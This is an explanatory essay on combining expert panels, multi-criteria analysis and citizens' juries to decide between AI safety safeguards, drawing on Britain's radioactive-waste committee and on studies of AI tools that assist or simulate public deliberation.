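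The US government already has plenty of information about what people want. In five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could add a specific proposal and evidence that support holds up after people hear opposing arguments. But if the administration can disregard its own voters, it can probably also disregard a few hundred people from around the world.

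In her August essay, Landemore proposes a broader public process ending in a global assembly and accepts that the result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces directly but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. That threat could work on a country that has to import its computing power. It would have the least effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and China is trying to make its own chips.

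A declaration that gains influence over decades may also come too late, because the companies measure their race in months. Landemore proposes starting with a quick online consultation and replacing its results with those of slower, more careful deliberation if there is time. The consultation would run on the AI companies' own platforms, which weakens the independence that she and Tang want from an assembly.

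The companies could still make a smaller commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate incident reporting and testing before release, and Austin objects that no public regulator will oversee it. Before setting its standards, the authority could ask a citizens' assembly how long a delay for outside testing is acceptable, and promise to follow the answer or publish its reasons for refusing. The White House has already agreed, in a voluntary accord with the companies, that they may meet to set safety standards, but it might still treat a long delay as the slowdown it has threatened to punish.

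## Which method suits which part of a dispute, and how can they be combined?

A regulator that uses one method for a whole dispute will ask some people questions they can't answer well. Experts on a Delphi panel can estimate how much risk outside testing removes, but they have no special authority on how long patients should wait for a useful medical model. Citizens can judge that, but forty of them can't work out in four days how often evaluators miss a dangerous capability. The safety group, the developer and the regulator know best what burdens each safeguard would place on them, and multi-criteria analysis makes them state what they would give up for it. But they can't speak for everyone else a dangerous model might harm.

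The methods also differ in cost and speed. In the table below, the sizes and durations of mini-publics are the OECD's averages, and the costs of juries and deliberative polls are Escobar and Elstub's estimates from 2017. Assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, *AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). The Delphi figures come from RAND's panel on AI policy and Saeri and colleagues' panel on AI risks. The MCDA workshop is the one that ranked drugs by harm.

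| Method | Participants | Time | Cost | Product | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | 24 to 272 experts | 2 to 3 months of surveys | Mostly staff time | Estimates and reasons | Experts may conform instead of learning |
| MCDA | Stakeholders, experts and an analyst | From a one-day workshop upwards | Mostly staff time | A ranking for each set of weights | Parties can misstate their priorities |
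| Citizens' jury | 34 citizens | 4 days | £10,000–£30,000 | Recommendations | Too small to measure public opinion |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 citizens | 19 days over 47 weeks | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Detailed recommendations | Slow |
| Deliberative poll | 226 citizens | Under 2 days | About £200,000 | Opinions before and after discussion | Covers only the organisers' questions |

### Britain's radioactive-waste committee

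The best-documented attempt to combine these methods was in British nuclear waste policy. Governments had been looking for a permanent way to deal with the country's most dangerous nuclear waste since the 1970s. In 1997 a minister rejected plans for an underground laboratory at Sellafield, in Cumbria, and the search stalled. In 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to find a solution that would be safe and inspire public confidence. Its members included people who had worked in the nuclear industry for years and a former chair of Greenpeace UK.

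*Strategic appraisal of environmental risks* (Dietz and Morton, 2011) describes how the committee worked; Morton had helped run its multi-criteria analysis. The committee drew up a long list of options and cut it to a shortlist. Scientists and other experts then scored the shortlisted options on each criterion. The public and stakeholders gave their views on how to weight the criteria, and committee members debated their own weights in workshops. The members tested whether the ranking held under reasonable changes, drawing on what the public and stakeholders had told them. They also judged each option as a whole, without adding up scores.

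CoRWM considered ethics separately. Its *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) explains that members held different ethical positions and paid particular attention to fairness between generations, which people can interpret in different ways. Burying the waste spares later generations the job of guarding it, while storing it leaves them free to choose a better solution, and expert scoring could not determine which of these we owe them.

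In July 2006 the committee recommended burying the waste deep underground, storing it safely until then, and looking for communities willing to host it. CoRWM reported that expert, public and ethical forms of knowledge had mostly reinforced one another. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same committee members debated the weights, discussed the ethics and made the overall judgement. Dietz and Morton note that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had already concluded in 1998 that deep burial was the best long-term option, while recognising that this was not yet widely accepted. The committee mainly succeeded in making the same answer more acceptable. Four citizens' juries and eight round tables of people from nuclear communities had each met three times during its work, and nearly everyone who responded to the draft recommendations supported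 them.

There was some conflict over how much CoRWM relied on scientists. In *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004), a House of Lords committee called it essential that CoRWM have more technical expertise of its own. In *The long-term management of radioactive waste* (2006), the Royal Society urged CoRWM to engage more effectively with scientists. Both bodies later welcomed its conclusions. Greenpeace (2006) objected that CoRWM's draft made deep burial seem more urgent than packaging and storing existing waste safely.

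Dietz and Morton think the committee handled uncertainty poorly. It turned doubts about burial into scores on criteria such as safety and flexibility, and described the remaining uncertainties in words, without probabilities. It asked for more research, but readers couldn't tell how large the doubts were or how much research would resolve them. The government didn't promise new money. A Delphi panel could have given readers this information by estimating probabilities.

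*Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) reports a different concern from a group of stakeholders from several European countries who followed the committee's work. They thought the process had very little contact with real politics because no community yet had to decide whether to take the waste, and some warned that this could backfire later. In 2013 Cumbria's county council voted to leave the search for a site, although two borough councils in the county wanted to continue, and Britain still has no deep repository. Similarly, a jury might endorse outside testing in principle, and the regulator might then find that no developer will give evaluators enough access.

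### Experts and citizens appraising the same options

CoRWM relied on experts for the scores and consulted the public mainly about the weights. In deliberative mapping, both groups appraise the options from start to finish. Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, in *Deliberative mapping*, describe it as combining quantitative decision analysis with public deliberation. Its developers wanted to keep experts from dominating the discussion, according to Involve's *Deliberative mapping*. They tried it on kidney transplants between 2001 and 2003, and a project in Norfolk used it in 2016 to compare ways of tackling climate change.

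The method builds on an earlier technique in which people give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion. Suppose experts score outside testing between 70 and 100 for harm reduction, while citizens score it between 20 and 100. Both groups think it could work very well, but the citizens see a much greater chance that it won't, perhaps because they expect developers to hide things from evaluators. Averaging the scores would hide the reason for the gap. A regulator that knew the reason could give evaluators a legal right of access, which would do more to reassure the citizens than explaining testing to them again.

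Burgess and colleagues found that deliberative mapping could show both where participants agreed and where they still disagreed. But the regulator receives two sets of appraisals instead of one ranking, and citizens have to spend time scoring technical performance. CoRWM's division of labour is quicker when the public trusts the experts, while deliberative mapping is more useful when that trust is missing. It may often be missing for AI, because many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

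Another way to combine methods is to divide the decision. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a citizens' committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur that awarded 381,500 francs to cultural projects in 2024. The 35 members at the final meeting let an algorithm allocate half the budget according to their votes. The algorithm gave each member an equal share of the money, which could go only to projects the member had approved, so a large majority couldn't take everything. The members allocated the other half by discussion. The algorithm chose 18 projects and the discussion 17. A regulator could divide a safety research fund this way, but not a decision on whether developers must wait for test results.

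### A combined process for the safeguard dispute

For the choice between outside testing, staged release and incident reporting, the regulator could combine the methods in five stages:

| Stage | Who takes part | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framing | The three parties, and a citizens' jury on its first weekend | A list of options and criteria |
| 2. Estimates | A Delphi panel | Medians, ranges and reasons, but no recommendation |
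| 3. Trade-offs | The three parties and an analyst | The trade-off on which the choice depends |
| 4. Judgement | The same jury on its second weekend | How much delay is acceptable, with the minority's reasons |
| 5. Decision | The regulator | A rule, published reasons and a review date |

The jury meets at the start because otherwise it could only choose among options drawn up by other people. Espejo reports that CoRWM believed earlier plans for nuclear waste had failed partly because officials studied the problem and made a decision before consulting anyone.

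Suppose the Delphi panel gives the same estimates as before. If the regulator deals with enforceability separately, the analyst can reduce the rest of the dispute to one number, the percentage of risk removed per week of delay. Moving from reporting to staged release removes another 12% of the risk and adds three weeks' delay, or 4% per week. Moving from staged release to testing removes another 4% and adds seven more weeks, or about 0.6% per week.

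The right safeguard therefore depends on how much a week of delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Testing suits anyone whose minimum reduction is below 0.6%, reporting suits anyone whose minimum is above 4%, and staged release suits everyone in between. The weights the parties gave earlier imply minimums of 0.2% for the safety group, 0.8% for the regulator and 4.8% for the developer, so the safety group would prefer testing, the regulator staged release and the developer reporting.

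The jury then considers that number. Most people would find it too abstract, so the facilitator could ask whether jurors would wait seven more weeks to remove another 4% of the risk, then vary the figures. Suppose nine of 40 jurors would accept a week's delay to remove less than 0.6% of the risk, 25 would require between 0.6% and 4%, and six would require more than 4%. The median juror, at 1%, favours staged release.

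If the jurors and the experts disagree, the regulator should first find out whether they disagree about a fact. An evaluator might have convinced the jurors that testing would remove far more than 20% of the risk. The jurors should send their reasons back to the panel. In the earlier example, a quarter of the panellists put the figure at 40% or above, so the jurors' view would have some expert support. At 1% per week, testing would be worth the extra seven weeks if it removed more than 23% of the risk, compared with 16% for staged release. The regulator could adopt staged release for now, pay for the experiment with planted flaws, and switch to testing if the results pointed to a figure above 23%.

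Some experts might accept the estimates but think the jury too impatient. They can correct a misunderstanding, for example if jurors thought each model update would need another ten weeks. But their opinions on how much delay is worth tolerating should count no more than anyone else's. The regulator could still overrule the jury, but it should say that it is making a different value judgement rather than present its decision as a technical correction.

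The jury might also reject all three options. If jurors can't accept a delay for medical models, they could propose an exemption, and the panel could estimate how much risk the exemption would add. If they refuse to weigh some catastrophes against delay at all, they could set a minimum standard that every option must meet.

### When the answer comes too late

This process would probably take about six months. Recruiting the jury and agreeing on the options might take two months, the Delphi panel another two or three, and the remaining stages at least one more. CoRWM took about two and a half years and had a budget of a few million pounds, according to Dietz and Morton. It could take that long because the waste was already in storage and would stay dangerous for tens of thousands of years. An AI developer may want to release a finished model within weeks, and might have replaced it by the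 end of a six-month process.

Estimates of what testing can find depend on current models and evaluators, whereas people's willingness to trade delay for safety probably changes more slowly. The regulator should therefore ask the jury for a general rule as well as a choice of safeguard. Suppose the jury would accept extra delay that removes at least 1% of the risk per week, and evaluators later become faster, so that outside testing takes five weeks instead of ten. Testing then takes only two weeks longer than staged release and still removes another 4% of the risk, or 2% per week. That meets the jury's rule, so the regulator could switch to testing without convening a new jury.

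The regulator would have to adjust the rule if the size of the risk changed. If the next model were twice as dangerous, removing 0.5% of its risk would prevent as much harm as removing 1% did before, so the threshold should fall by half. A serious accident might also change how long the public is willing to wait, so the regulator would need to ask again.

### Can AI tools shorten the work?

AI can save organisers a lot of reading. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. But Weinberg warns that summaries can lose uncommon views, and that the drive to process responses faster works against the slow reflection that makes deliberation valuable.

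Software can also help people spend their meeting time on what they disagree about. In December 2024, vTaiwan, a public consultation project, held a round table on how Taiwan should regulate AI. Yang and Bachmann explain that the organisers used Polis, a platform on which people rate one another's statements, to see where participants agreed and disagreed. The Swiss assembly on AI spent much of its four days choosing which problems to discuss, and an online vote beforehand might have freed some of that time.

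The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, was an early attempt to have AI mediate a discussion. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This could save a jury hours of drafting, but a system that selects for wide support may also produce vague text.

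Researchers at Google DeepMind later used AI to prepare people for group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. About 62% of the chatbot groups had better discussions than the median video group, judging by how well people justified their views and how they treated opposing ones. Written reflection made no detectable difference.

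The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, which is encouraging for a jury with a mix of views. But the same AI model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. People's opinions also changed by about the same amount in all three conditions. The chatbot seems to be an easy way to improve a discussion, but it would add seven minutes to the process.

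Simulating the citizens would save far more time, but so far it doesn't work. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the 2017 poll that led South Korea to finish two nuclear reactors. They built 498 AI agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents, and repeated the test with six models.

| | Real participants | Simulated participants, across six models |
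|---|---|---|
| Favoured finishing the reactors at the start | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| Favoured finishing them at the end | 59% | 31% to 49% |

The percentages leave out people who chose neither side. With every model, most agents ended up wanting to cancel the reactors, so a government that relied on any of these simulations would have made the opposite decision. All six models gave the real result correctly when Jang and colleagues asked them directly, so the agents didn't lack that information. Discussion explained little of the change, since agents that never saw one another's arguments ended up with similar opinions.

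The simulations also left out much of the variety in real opinion. On a Korean survey about the environment, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers almost half the time, while two real people matched in the same way did so less than 8% of the time. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using agents to bring out arguments. An organiser could use them to look for gaps in a jury's briefing booklet before the parties check it, though nobody yet knows how well the agents' arguments match those real people would raise.

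AI tools can also put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, gave 1,850 Germans short descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, and varied whether a person or an AI system would do them. When AI did the task, people were 0.3 points less interested in joining, compared with an average answer of about 4, and expected the discussion to be worse by a similar amount. Participants had only read about the tools, so some might have changed their minds after trying them.

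The average effect was small, but it was concentrated among people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI. This matters more for a jury on AI safeguards than for one on housing, because the people most worried about AI would be the most likely to stay away, which would bias the result. The organisers could reduce the problem by using human facilitators, limiting AI to tasks such as translation, and setting recruitment quotas for attitudes to AI.

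AI may be more useful after the decision, when the regulator has to explain it to people who disagree. Fulay and colleagues had an AI system interview people about their experiences of work, then turned the interviews into an interactive map of opinions with voice recordings. In an experiment, 181 people faced hypothetical decisions they had opposed. Those who explored the map considered the process more legitimate and understood other people's views better, but they weren't consistently more willing to talk to their opponents. A developer that had lost ten weeks of sales because of a real decision might be harder to convince that the process was legitimate.

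### Standing panels and review dates

A regulator can save more time by doing the slow work in advance. It could keep a panel of 60 citizens who each serve for a year, with half replaced every six months. The members would already know what outside testing is, so they could meet within a fortnight when a new kind of model appeared. A standing Delphi panel could update its estimates in a single round. The radioactive-waste committee became something like a standing panel of experts. The Royal Society had called for an independent successor to oversee the next phase, and a committee with the same name still advises the government.

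Citizens who spent a year on a standing panel about AI would become less like the public they were chosen to resemble, and lobbyists would have time to identify them. The regulator could check for both problems by putting the same question to a new jury once a year. Suppose the panel would accept a week's delay only if it removed at least 3% of the risk, while the new jury would accept it for 1%. The panel might have learned something about the drawbacks of delay, or it might have grown too close to the developers. The regulator could ask both groups for their reasons to judge which was more likely.

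Scheduled reviews are cheaper. A rule could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it, and the regulator could review it sooner if testing became much faster or a serious incident occurred. This works when the regulator can tighten safeguards later, but not when anyone can download the model. Before a release like that, the regulator would need a cautious temporary rule, such as requiring the developer to offer the model only through its own servers until the panel and the jury had finished.
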